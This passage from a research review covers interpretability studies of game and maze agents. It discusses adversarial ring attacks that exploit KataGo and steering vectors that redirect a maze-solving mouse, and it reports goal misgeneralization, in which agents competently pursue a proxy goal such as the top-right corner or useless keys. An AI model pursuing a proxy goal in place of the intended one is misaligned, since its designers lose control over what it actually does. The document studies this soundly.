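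The researchers warn that the problem may not originate in layer 26, since the checkpoints already differ several layers earlier. They recommend the two channels as a starting point for further study and possibly for interventions to make KataGo more robust. An obvious first intervention is activation patching, which would involve running the network on the board with the complete ring, replacing M4 and K15 with their activations from the board with the broken ring, and checking whether the estimated chance of winning becomes realistic. If it did, the mistaken assessment would have to pass through those channels. It might still arise earlier, so the experiment would have to be repeated from about layer 11 onwards. If nothing changed, other channels might be carrying the same information.

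Four pairs is also a small sample. A program could generate hundreds of rings of different sizes and positions, along with hundreds of irrelevant changes. This would show how reliably the two channels respond to rings and how often they respond to something else.

### Counting the same liberties again

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation for this error. A convolutional network has to pass information from point to point, one layer at a time. Wu suggests that it learns to estimate a group's strength by passing counts of liberties along the connected stones. Each stone adds its own liberties to the count it receives from one side and passes the total to the other. This works if the group has ends, even if it branches. In a ring, the counts never reach an end, so they can keep going round and include the same liberties several times.

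A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Number the stones along a group and let cᵢ be the number of liberties assigned to stone i, with each liberty assigned to only one stone. Let Rᵢ(t) be the count that has reached stone i from the left after t layers. Then

Rᵢ(t) = cᵢ₋₁ + Rᵢ₋₁(t − 1), with Rᵢ(0) = 0.

The count from the right, Lᵢ(t), follows the same rule in the other direction. The estimate at stone i for the whole group is cᵢ + Rᵢ(t) + Lᵢ(t).

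Twelve stones are just enough to form a ring around a two-by-two square. Suppose every third stone has one liberty, for a total of four. If the stones form a line, the counts from both sides stop growing once they have covered every stone, and the estimate at each stone is the correct total of four. In a ring, the first stone is next to the twelfth, so the counts keep growing. After 12 layers, a stone with no liberty of its own has received four from each side, so its estimate is eight. After 24 layers, its estimate is 16. A single gap in the ring would bring the estimate back to four, which is why one stone could make such a large difference.

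Wu had described the idea more simply in an earlier forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, under the name lightvector. Wu compared the network's method to walking along a group in every direction and counting eyes or liberties until the group ends. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers can recognise them directly. Large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of natural games, by Wu's estimate. The network would need a more complicated method to track which stones it had already counted, and training is unlikely to produce one for such rare cases.

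Wu's tests support part of this. The misjudgement disappeared when Wu edited positions to break the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, also misjudged rings badly. But these tests only examined the programs' outputs, and Wu acknowledges having no direct evidence of the counting. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that the explanation is broadly right, or at least the part about convolution combined with scarce data.

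Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo doesn't have to count liberties from scratch, because a separate algorithm supplies liberty counts as inputs to the network. In their first three pairs, these counts are the same whether the ring is complete or broken. This complicates the simplest explanation, that KataGo overestimates a ring's liberties, because it would have to do so despite receiving better information. It may instead be overcounting eyes, or some broader measure of how many moves the opponent would need to capture the group.

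A simpler possibility is that the network may have learned to treat large rings as safe without counting anything, because they are often alive in ordinary games. A test using eyes could distinguish the two explanations. In this test, a ring touches only enemy groups that have two eyes each. The ring can't capture any of them, so extra liberties won't save it, and it needs two eyes of its own. If the network counts eyes repeatedly, it should judge a ring with one eye to be safe, because it has counted that eye twice, and a ring with no eyes to be dead, because there is nothing to count. A network that treats large rings as safe should wrongly judge both to be safe.

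Researchers could also look for the count inside the network by training linear probes to read the number of eyes or liberties from each layer. They would train the probes only on groups without rings, then apply them to a ring. The predicted number should keep rising from layer to layer past the true one, but level off if the ring has a gap. A stronger test would be to replace the activations at one stone of the ring with those from the board where the ring is broken. If counts travel around the ring, doing this in enough layers should block them and have much the same effect as breaking the ring.

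The published analysis fits both explanations. The differences grow gradually from layer 11 to layer 22, as we would expect if the network were accumulating a count, but also if it needed that many layers to recognise a large shape. No later study appears to have traced the mistake through KataGo's network.

### Retraining KataGo against rings

Later attempts to fix the weakness give indirect evidence about its cause. Training on ring positions worked well against the original adversary. Without search, KataGo had lost all 1,048 games to it, while a network from May 2023, after about five months of such training, lost only 118 of 2,000. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 network when that network used 4,096 visits. The adversary still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of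 the board rather than in a corner.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence trained an attacker and a defender alternately for nine rounds, and the other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table shows how often each program lost to an adversary trained to beat it by capturing rings. The second result for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same project.

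| Program | Visits | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages show that every defended program still had the weakness, but they can't be used to rank the defences because the adversaries had different amounts of training.

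In each of the nine rounds, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It usually learned to beat that attacker and all earlier ones, as long as it used at least a little search. But the next attacker found another kind of ring, which differed in its size, its position or the stones inside it. To human players these differences are subtle and hardly affect how difficult the ring is to defend. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the defenders learned did not carry over smoothly from one variation to the next.

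If training on rings had taught the network to count each liberty or eye only once, it should not have misjudged a ring of a new size. It seems instead to have learned corrections for particular families of rings. The changes in M4 and K15 between checkpoints may therefore show where the network applies such a correction, which need not be where the original mistake arises. The retrained checkpoint could be tested on one of the newer kinds of ring. If it misjudged that ring and the two channels went back to behaving as they did in Latest, the case for their involvement would be much stronger.

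### Is convolution to blame?

Wu's explanation relies on convolutional networks passing information between neighbouring points. A transformer doesn't have this restriction, since each layer can combine information from any two points on the board. Wu said beforehand that a transformer might or might not have the same problem.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer entirely through self-play. With 32,768 visits, it plays at about the level of top human professionals, just short of superhuman according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary adapted to it. With 512 visits, it also lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

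Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, and suggest self-play as a likely one. The result shows that a program can have this weakness without convolution, but convolution may still contribute to KataGo's mistake, because two networks can make the same error for different reasons. A transformer could also learn to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, if that were the easiest method that worked in nearly all its training games. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

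In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the type of network does affect how often it loses to the adversary. They compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. Each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4 per cent of these games and the mixed network lost 23.9 per cent.

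Both networks also predicted who would own the stones in each ring, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always predicting 0, meaning undecided, would give an error of 1. The mixed network was therefore confidently wrong much less often, but on average it did no better than always predicting 0. No adversary trained specifically against the mixed network, and KataGo's retrained networks also did well until an adversary trained against them.

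Ju and colleagues trained both of these networks on a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. The convolutional one still misjudged rings, which suggests that the weakness doesn't depend on self-play. Large, endangered rings are very rare in both human games and self-play, so the scarcity of examples looks like the more general cause. The type of network may then determine how badly it generalises from those few examples.

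KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often. Rings hardly ever occur in its customers' games, so the new networks may not judge them any better. These networks would be worth testing on the same four pairs of boards.

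### Ladders in Leela Zero

Researchers have intervened on the activations of another Go program, Leela Zero, to study a different long-range pattern, the ladder. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly threatens to capture a group, and the defender can only extend it by one stone each time, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. If they reach the edge, the defender loses the whole group, but if they run into another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the group escapes. The attacker should start a ladder only if there is no breaker in its path, and a breaker can be as far away as the other side of the board.

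Leela Zero was a better subject for this than KataGo, which receives the outcome of ladders as an input from a separate algorithm. Leela Zero's network has 40 layers, each a block of two convolutions with 256 channels. The researchers constructed 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a breaker. Without the breaker, the network gave the move that continues the ladder an average log probability of −0.925, which corresponds to 39.7 per cent. With the breaker, the average was −3.375, or 3.4 per cent.

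They then ran the network on the board without a breaker, inserted activations from the board with one, and calculated

effect = (patched − without) / (with − without),

where each term is a log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means that the inserted activations made no difference, and an effect of 1 means that the network responded as if the breaker were there.

Replacing channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 0.799. This lowers the log probability to −0.925 − 0.799 × 2.45 = −2.88, or a probability of about 5.6 per cent. The next most influential channel had an effect of 0.157. Replacing channel 118 changed 1,805 numbers, 361 in each of five layers, and made the network respond much as if the board had an extra stone.

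The KataGo analysis and the ladder study both used minimal pairs and found channels that differed between the boards, but only the ladder study showed that changing a channel changes the program's choice of move. The pairs also made its intervention fairly realistic, since the inserted activations came from a board that differed by just one stone.

Channel 118, however, seems to indicate only whether a defending stone lies on a certain diagonal path. It does not detect ladders themselves. When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the channel's activations hardly changed, although the network's preferred moves changed completely. Other parts of the network must determine whether the defending stone matters. M4 and K15 might likewise affect KataGo's judgement of rings without representing rings.

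The researchers identified the channel but couldn't fully explain how the network computes it. They found 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but together these accounted for only about 40 per cent of its effect. Their results also cover only one of the four diagonal directions, although the others seem to have similar channels.

A ring would probably be harder to trace than a ladder. Each of Leela Zero's layers can pass information at most two points in each direction, and channel 118 registers the ladder breaker by about the fifth layer, almost as soon as information about it can arrive. In KataGo, the differences related to rings become pronounced only after more than 20 layers, by which time many channels may have contributed. Rings also vary more than ladders, since they can differ in size, shape and the stones inside them. Leela Zero may still be the better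 program for testing Wu's explanation, because it also misjudges rings but receives no liberty counts as inputs. The network would have to compute any count found in its activations.

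## A maze agent that heads for the wrong place

KataGo loses its rings because it misjudges them, but an agent can also fail by navigating well to the wrong place. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes walks past it towards the corner. The researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese, and they could redirect the mouse by changing a single activation. They learned much less about why it heads for the corner.

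### Goal misgeneralization

The network came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If a mouse bumps into walls in an unfamiliar maze, it has lost its ability to navigate, but if it takes the shortest route to an empty corner, it can still navigate and is pursuing the wrong goal.

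To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R, and

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d.

A device is any fixed rule for moving, whether or not it serves a goal, and η is the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first sum than under the second. In a small grid world, the researchers tested an agent that always walked to the goal's old position. The negative log probability of its path was 14.1 under the first sum and 30 under the second, so the path was millions of times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal than if it was following a device. For an agent that got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, so a device explained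 its path better.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. The omission matters in the mouse's case because the mouse still reaches the cheese in most unfamiliar mazes.

Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization when training is varied enough to teach real skills but a simpler goal, called a proxy, correlates with the reward throughout. In CoinRun, the proxy was reaching the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. The critic and the policy had learned different proxies. The critic's value estimate was highest at the end wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy moved the agent through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

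Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks on the maze task. The nth network learned in mazes where the cheese was on a random free square within the n-by-n region at the top right. With n = 1, the agent learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. Agents trained with larger regions were more likely to find cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Researchers have since used the task to test training methods that might prevent the problem, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt it under the name Cheese in the Corner.

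Mini and colleagues chose the network with n = 5. It has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and at every step it receives an image of the whole maze. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The cheese could be on any free square of the region, so going to the corner wasn't enough to earn the reward, as the researchers point out in the comments on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), their first blog post about the project. A network that had learned only to go to the corner would have missed much of the cheese in training, so this one must also have learned something about cheese.

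### When does the mouse go for the cheese?

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so you can't tell from the mouse's route which of the two it is heading for. The researchers therefore looked for mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They sampled 10,000 mazes and dropped those without such a square and those with the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

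The researchers then used logistic regression to predict the outcome from features of the maze. Three distances had stable effects, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was greater. The table shows how much accuracy on new mazes fell when the researchers left out one of them.

| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
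| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| None (always predict that the mouse reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |

The three features remove 11 of the 28.6 percentage points of error, a little over a third. Most of that reduction comes from the cheese's distance from the corner. In one maze in the blog post, the mouse detours four squares to fetch cheese near the corner, while in another it doesn't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

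Mini and colleagues draw attention to the last of the three distances, the straight-line distance to the cheese. If an agent maximizes discounted reward, only the number of steps to the cheese should affect its choice. They conclude that visual closeness makes the agent more likely to pursue the cheese. But the two distances are strongly correlated, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the regression's score by only 0.7 points. In the same regression for 13 of the networks, its coefficient was zero for three and had the opposite sign for one. The researchers are more cautious about this feature than about the number of steps.

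They also conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one prevails. Predictable behaviour alone doesn't establish this, because a single-goal network that is worse at recognising cheese far from the corner would produce similar statistics. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the network detects the cheese that the mouse ignores.

The mouse heads for the corner even when there is no cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a network from the same project and removed the cheese from a maze. The mouse still moved up, towards the corner, with a probability of more than 80 per cent. In a maze where the way to the corner led left, it went left with a probability of 96 per cent, so it had not simply learned to go up. Each result comes from a single maze, but both agree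 with what Mini and colleagues saw across many.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues focused on a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. They built an editor that displayed these activations while they moved the cheese around a maze. Every move produced a minimal pair, with the same walls and mouse but the cheese in a different place.

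Channel 55's activations were positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. The researchers inspected all 128 channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the cheese this way. When they set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became slightly less inclined to seek cheese, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change.

Selecting channels by eye is reasonable for a first search, but it sets no threshold for what counts as tracking. It also can't show whether a channel contains other, less visible information, such as the position of nearby walls, so the researchers tested for that with activation patching.

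### Swapping the channels between mazes

The researchers ran the network on maze B and saved the values of the 11 channels. They then ran it on maze A, replaced the values in those 11 channels with the saved ones, and ran the later layers on the result. The other 117 channels kept their values from maze A.

If the 11 channels contain only the location of the cheese, replacing their values with the saved ones should make the mouse behave as if the cheese were where it is in maze B. When the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, nothing should change, because the saved values are identical to the ones they replace. In 200 mazes, the researchers checked whether the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square. It did in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

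The 11 per cent rules out the strict version of the hypothesis, under which it would have been zero. The channels must also contain other information about the maze that affects the mouse's choice, probably the layout of the walls. It is harder to tell how much the network normally relies on this information, because after the swap 11 channels describe one maze and 117 describe another. This mismatch never happens in ordinary play and may itself disturb the later layers.

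The 40 per cent should be compared with the 11 per cent, because swapping in activations from another maze sometimes changes the likeliest action wherever the cheese is. The change of location therefore accounts for about 29 points. The 60 per cent of mazes in which the likeliest action didn't change don't count against the hypothesis, because the first step towards the new location is often the same as the first step towards the old one, and the mouse ignores cheese in many places anyway.

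A second measure gives weaker results. For this measure, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters for the first group and not for the second, as it should. But about 70 per cent of the first group's effect remains even when the location is the same. The researchers had expected a clearer difference. They suggest that the channels they picked have large effects in general, and that averaging over all squares hides big changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice. The result for decision squares supports the second explanation.

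### Steering the mouse with one activation

If the later layers use a positive patch in channel 55 to locate the cheese, an artificial patch should attract the mouse too. The researchers picked a target square and found the corresponding position in channel 55. At every step, they set that single activation to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often walked to the target and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets close to the route from the starting square to the top-right corner and often failed for targets far from that route.

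To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated for each target square

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₜ)^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps on the direct path to the square and πᵢ is the probability that the mouse takes the right action at step i. The average of P over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55. It was 0.695 when the researchers set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0.

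These are averages per step, not the chance that the mouse arrives. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk a 10-step path without a detour or pause 1.3 per cent of the time (0.647¹⁰). With 0.695, it would do so 2.6 per cent of the time. The mouse can also arrive after wandering, so its real success rate is higher, but the small difference between the averages corresponds to a noticeable difference in control.

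Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits besides those that run through the 11 channels. This is plausible and resembles the CoinRun result, where removing one feature blinded the agent to only some of the buzzsaws. But the comparison may understate the effect of the 11 channels, because real cheese produces a whole pattern in each channel and the edit imitates that pattern with a single number. A better test would copy the activations of all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square into the same maze without cheese. Any attraction still missing would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

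### The cheese vector

The researchers had found channel 55 with the help of a cruder method, a steering vector that changes the whole layer at once. Let A(m, c, p) be the layer's activations in maze m with the cheese at c and the mouse at p, and let p₀ be the starting square. The cheese vector is

v = A(m, c, p₀) − A(m, ∅, p₀),

where ∅ means that there is no cheese. As the mouse moves through the maze, the researchers replace the layer's activations at every step with

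A(m, c, p) + αv.

Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector, and α = 1 adds it.

The blog post illustrates the calculation with a layer of two units. Suppose that at the starting square the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. Then v = (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Subtracting v at the starting square gives (0, 2), the activations without cheese, so the mouse must act as if there were no cheese. This isn't guaranteed once the mouse has moved. If the activations at another square are (2, 5) with cheese and (1, 3) without, subtracting v gives (1, 4), which matches neither. Whether the edit still works there depends on how the difference affects the later layers.

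Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse turned towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size, by contrast, made the mouse behave incoherently, so the vector does more than disturb the network. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

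Adding the cheese vector had practically no effect. The mouse did not seek cheese any more than before, although it had been ignoring the cheese in many mazes and so had room to improve.

A second vector behaves the other way round. Grietzer had noticed that the corner attracts the mouse more strongly if a corridor reaches the very top-right square of the grid. Turner, who supervised the project, therefore took a maze m, opened such a corridor to make a maze m′, and calculated

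w = A(m′, c, p₀) − A(m, c, p₀).

(The formula in the paper's main text reverses the order of the mazes and omits the cheese from one, but the paper's appendix and Turner's post both give the order used here.) Adding w made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, even in mazes where it had previously stopped short. Subtracting w did not make it less likely to go there, and Turner writes that he doesn't know why.

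When the researchers combined the two edits, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The cheese vector also worked in the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, except the n = 1 network, which never goes out of its way for cheese, and possibly the n = 2 network, where the result was ambiguous.

### Why would a vector work in only one direction?

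Mini and colleagues call the top-right vector "motivational" and suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority, which adding the vector would raise. But if each vector measured the strength of a motive, reversing it should have the opposite effect, and for both vectors it has almost none.

Both results could occur if the later layers respond to changes in an activation only within a limited range. Suppose this range is 0 to 1, so that the layers depend on an activation a only through g(a) = min(max(a, 0), 1), and that a = 1 when the network detects a feature and 0 when it doesn't.

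| Vector | Feature in the original maze | Response g before | After adding 1 | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Present | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-right | Absent | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cheese is already in the maze, so it can be hidden but not made more present, while the corridor to the extreme corner is absent and can only be added. The blog post suggests the first half of this explanation, that stronger evidence of cheese makes no difference to a network that already detects it. The lower limit, that an absent corridor can't be removed, is also realistic, because one path out of this layer starts by replacing negative values with zero.

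The explanation also fits the result for single activations, where adding a signal for cheese attracts the mouse to an empty square but does nothing if cheese is already there. Researchers could test the explanation by reversing the starting conditions. Subtracting w in a maze that has the corridor should weaken the pull of the corner, and adding v in a maze with the cheese removed should restore the search for it. Both must work at the starting square because of how the vectors are defined, so only results at other squares would test the explanation.

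Another observation also suggests that the vectors represent the maze. When Turner added a top-right vector from a small maze in a larger one, the mouse sometimes went to the middle of the larger maze. If the vector had represented a general desire for the corner, the mouse would have gone to the larger maze's corner. The researchers surround small mazes with padding, so presumably the small maze's corner was near the middle of the image and the vector marked that place.

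Differences in average activations call for caution more generally when a network has no memory. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes and tried to steer it towards the upper one. They subtracted the average activations on lower-route journeys from those on upper-route journeys. Adding the result to the network's activations left the probability of taking the upper route at 0.41, compared with 0.43 without steering. At the fork, the network receives the same observation before either choice, so its activations are the same and their difference is zero. The average difference comes only from squares that the agent reaches after it has chosen. When they instead built a vector from the gradients of the actions, adding it raised the probability to 0.82.

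The mouse's vectors avoid this failure because they come from comparing two different mazes instead of two choices in one maze. But for the same reason, they can only contain differences in what the network observes. In a network without memory, the motive can't change unless the image does.

### Knowing where the cheese is and wanting it

In the comments on the blog post, a reader called CatGoddess questioned why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might instead encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and an agent with a false belief about the cheese's location will walk to the wrong square even if its goal stays the same. Another reader applied similar reasoning to the cheese vector. Removing the cheese from the image would stop the mouse from seeking it, and subtracting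 the vector might have the same effect a few layers later, while the network is still processing the image.

The researchers largely accept the second objection. Subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese in some mazes, but the results differed in a few others. Mini and colleagues therefore regard "hiding the cheese" as a good approximation but not a full explanation. The reader also proposed a useful experiment in which the vector is subtracted at one layer after another. The layer where this stops working should be where the network has begun to plan its moves.

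They disagreed more with the first objection, for two reasons. First, they used "motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the network's calculation attracts the mouse to a place that moves with the cheese. Any motive has to consist of simple operations that don't individually look like motives, and a channel that marks the target is one of them. Second, the channels aren't interchangeable. Editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channels 55 and 88 has much broader effects. Each channel may therefore start a slightly different search for cheese under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of the cheese's location would not do.

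CatGoddess agreed that motives must reduce to simple parts, but argued that changing beliefs is a poor way to control a more capable agent, which might respond to a false belief with a complicated plan that nobody can predict. Changing the agent's values would be more dependable, if it has a separable part that holds them. The researchers replied that they were mainly interested in how motives develop, not in this kind of control.

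The evidence favours CatGoddess's description of the channels themselves. The patching experiment shows that they mostly convey a location, and the vectors behave like signals that something is present. The researchers' definition is also coherent, but it applies to the channels together with the later layers that turn a location into movement, which the researchers did not trace. The two descriptions are hard to separate by experiment in this task because the mouse uses the cheese's location only to approach it. If an agent sometimes had to approach the cheese and sometimes avoid it, moving the signal in channel 55 would show which description was right. If the channel encoded a location, the change would redirect both the approach and the avoidance, but if it encoded a wish, it should not make the mouse avoid anything. Agents that pursue several targets in turn come closer to such a test.

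### Where the mouse goes wrong

Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked for the cause of the wrong turns in the last convolutional layer of the same network. The method again began with a minimal pair, two mazes that differed in one wall, which decided whether the mouse had to go up or right to reach the cheese. The activations in channel 121 added up to 36.7 when the way led up and 1.9 when it led right. Rotated versions of the mazes gave the same pattern, with a sum above 35 whenever the way to the cheese led up and about 10 or less otherwise.

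Betley then collected full-size mazes in which the mouse stood on a decision square and channel 121's activations summed to more than 30. The cheese was in the training region in 1,000 of these mazes and elsewhere in the other 1,000.

| Location of the cheese | Cheese is up | Corner is up | Mouse goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training region | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Elsewhere | 39.1% | 60.9% | 95.1% |

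The mouse moves in the direction the channel indicates almost as reliably in unfamiliar mazes as in familiar ones, but that direction changes. When the cheese is in the training region, the channel points to the cheese and almost never to the corner, which lies in a different direction. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel points to the corner more than half the time. Channel 73, which does the same for moves to the right, gave nearly identical figures. Betley warns that the contrast may be exaggerated, because the decision squares are on average closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region.

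To test whether the channel causes the mouse to go up, Betley placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 smaller mazes and set channel 121 to zero. If the channel does push the mouse up, removing it should help, because going up is rarely useful in these mazes. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of the mazes, compared with 40 per cent before. It succeeded in 157 mazes where it had previously failed and failed in 35 where it had previously succeeded. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse up, because damaging a network seldom improves its performance. It is weaker evidence about misgeneralization, because blocking any upward push would help when the cheese is at the bottom. Other channels in the layer also give directions, and Betley found at least ten whose direction was recognisable.

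The two studies together suggest that the error arises between the middle of the network and the last convolutional layer, where the network turns locations and walls into a direction. Halfway through the network, channel 55 marks the cheese even when it is far from the corner. When Mini and colleagues copied the 11 channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse still usually went to the top right. By the last convolutional layer, the channels for direction often point along the route to the corner. The network therefore seems to detect the cheese, but the corner then has more influence on the direction. This evidence comes from pictures from a modest number of mazes. Comparing how strongly the 11 channels respond when the mouse fetches the cheese and when it ignores it, with the cheese in the same position, would show whether the signal is equally strong in both cases.

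The mouse walks to the corner because the final layers still follow channels that reliably led to the cheese in training, and those channels now point to the corner. It is unknown why they point there. The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues studied in most detail are part of the search for cheese, which is what the mouse was supposed to learn. No one has identified corresponding channels for the corner. Applying the top-right vector in the middle of the network can strengthen the mouse's tendency to go to the corner, but the vector changes all 128 channels at once, so it doesn't identify which ones are responsible.

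Betley guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then gradually learned to find the cheese, and training ended before the earlier goal had disappeared. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some indirect support. They trained 96 agents to find one kind of object in a maze and then another, and tested which objects the agents preferred when choosing between two. After the second stage of training, the agents still valued the colour or shape of their first target, even if it was no longer related to the reward. But Brown and Young changed the target between stages, whereas the mouse had the same reward throughout. Checkpoints from the mouse's training would allow a direct test. If Betley is right, early versions of the mouse should go to the corner before they can find the cheese, and channel 121 should already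 point there.

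## A key-collecting agent with several targets

The maze mouse had only cheese to collect, so a channel that marks cheese can't be distinguished from one that marks whatever the agent should fetch next. In a master's thesis that Jonathan Shock supervised at the University of Cape Town, researchers studied an agent that has to fetch up to four objects in a fixed order. Most of the channels they examined responded to every object, at different strengths. Adding the same number to every activation in a layer was enough to send the agent to a different object, but the evidence only partly supports their explanation for this.

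### The game and the agent

In the game Heist, the agent has to reach a gem in a maze. In the hardest levels, the gem is behind three coloured locks. As *EnvGen* (2024) explains, each lock opens only after the one before it, so the agent has to collect the blue key, then the green, then the red. Easier levels have fewer keys or none. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the gem.

The network follows the design of the CoinRun study and has five convolutional layers. The results below cover four of them, conv1a, conv2a, conv3a and conv4a. After the convolutional layers come three fully connected layers, fc1 to fc3, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The agent trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of random levels, because this small network couldn't learn the game from a few hundred fixed levels. The trained agent's average reward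 was 9.99 out of 10.

The researchers had planned to study how the agent chooses between targets, and expected it to take the most efficient route. But when they removed all the locks, so that the agent could walk straight to the gem, it still fetched the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time. This is another example of goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept fetching a key that had always been worth fetching in training but was now useless.

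### One path, four objects

To find out how the network represents its target, the researchers used what they call a parallel rollout. They placed the agent at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, with an object at the end of one arm, and recorded a single walk. For each step, they made four versions of the picture that differed only in whether the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem.

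They then averaged each channel over all its locations, which gave one number per channel, step and object. Many channels were active for all four objects but at consistently different levels. To compare the curves for two objects, x and y, they calculated the correlation

r = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)² · Σₜ (yₜ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the walk. The correlations averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a.

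Subtracting the averages removes any constant gap between the curves. If a channel's values are 1, 2, 4 and 3 with the blue key and 6, 7, 9 and 8 with the gem, the correlation is 1, although each gem value is 5 higher. The researchers conclude that the network uses the same mechanism for every object and indicates which object it is by the size of the activation.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the four pictures at each step differ only in one small object, while the agent's movement changes all four in the same way. Even a channel that ignored the object would have a correlation of 1. Only the gaps between the curves show that the channels distinguish the objects, and those gaps might just reflect colour, since a filter that responds strongly to blue will respond less to green regardless of the agent's goal.

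In the T-shaped maze, the only object is also the only possible target, so the experiment can't separate the two. One way to separate them would be to show the same green key in two pictures, once alone and once with a blue key elsewhere in the maze. The green key's colour and position would stay the same, but it would be the next target in only one picture.

### Adding one number to a layer

If the size of the activations represents the target, shifting them all should change where the agent goes. The researchers built a cross-shaped maze without locks, put one of the four objects in each arm and shuffled the positions between trials. They then added the same constant c to a layer's activations at every location and in every channel.

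| Layer | Constant added | Object | Share of trials |
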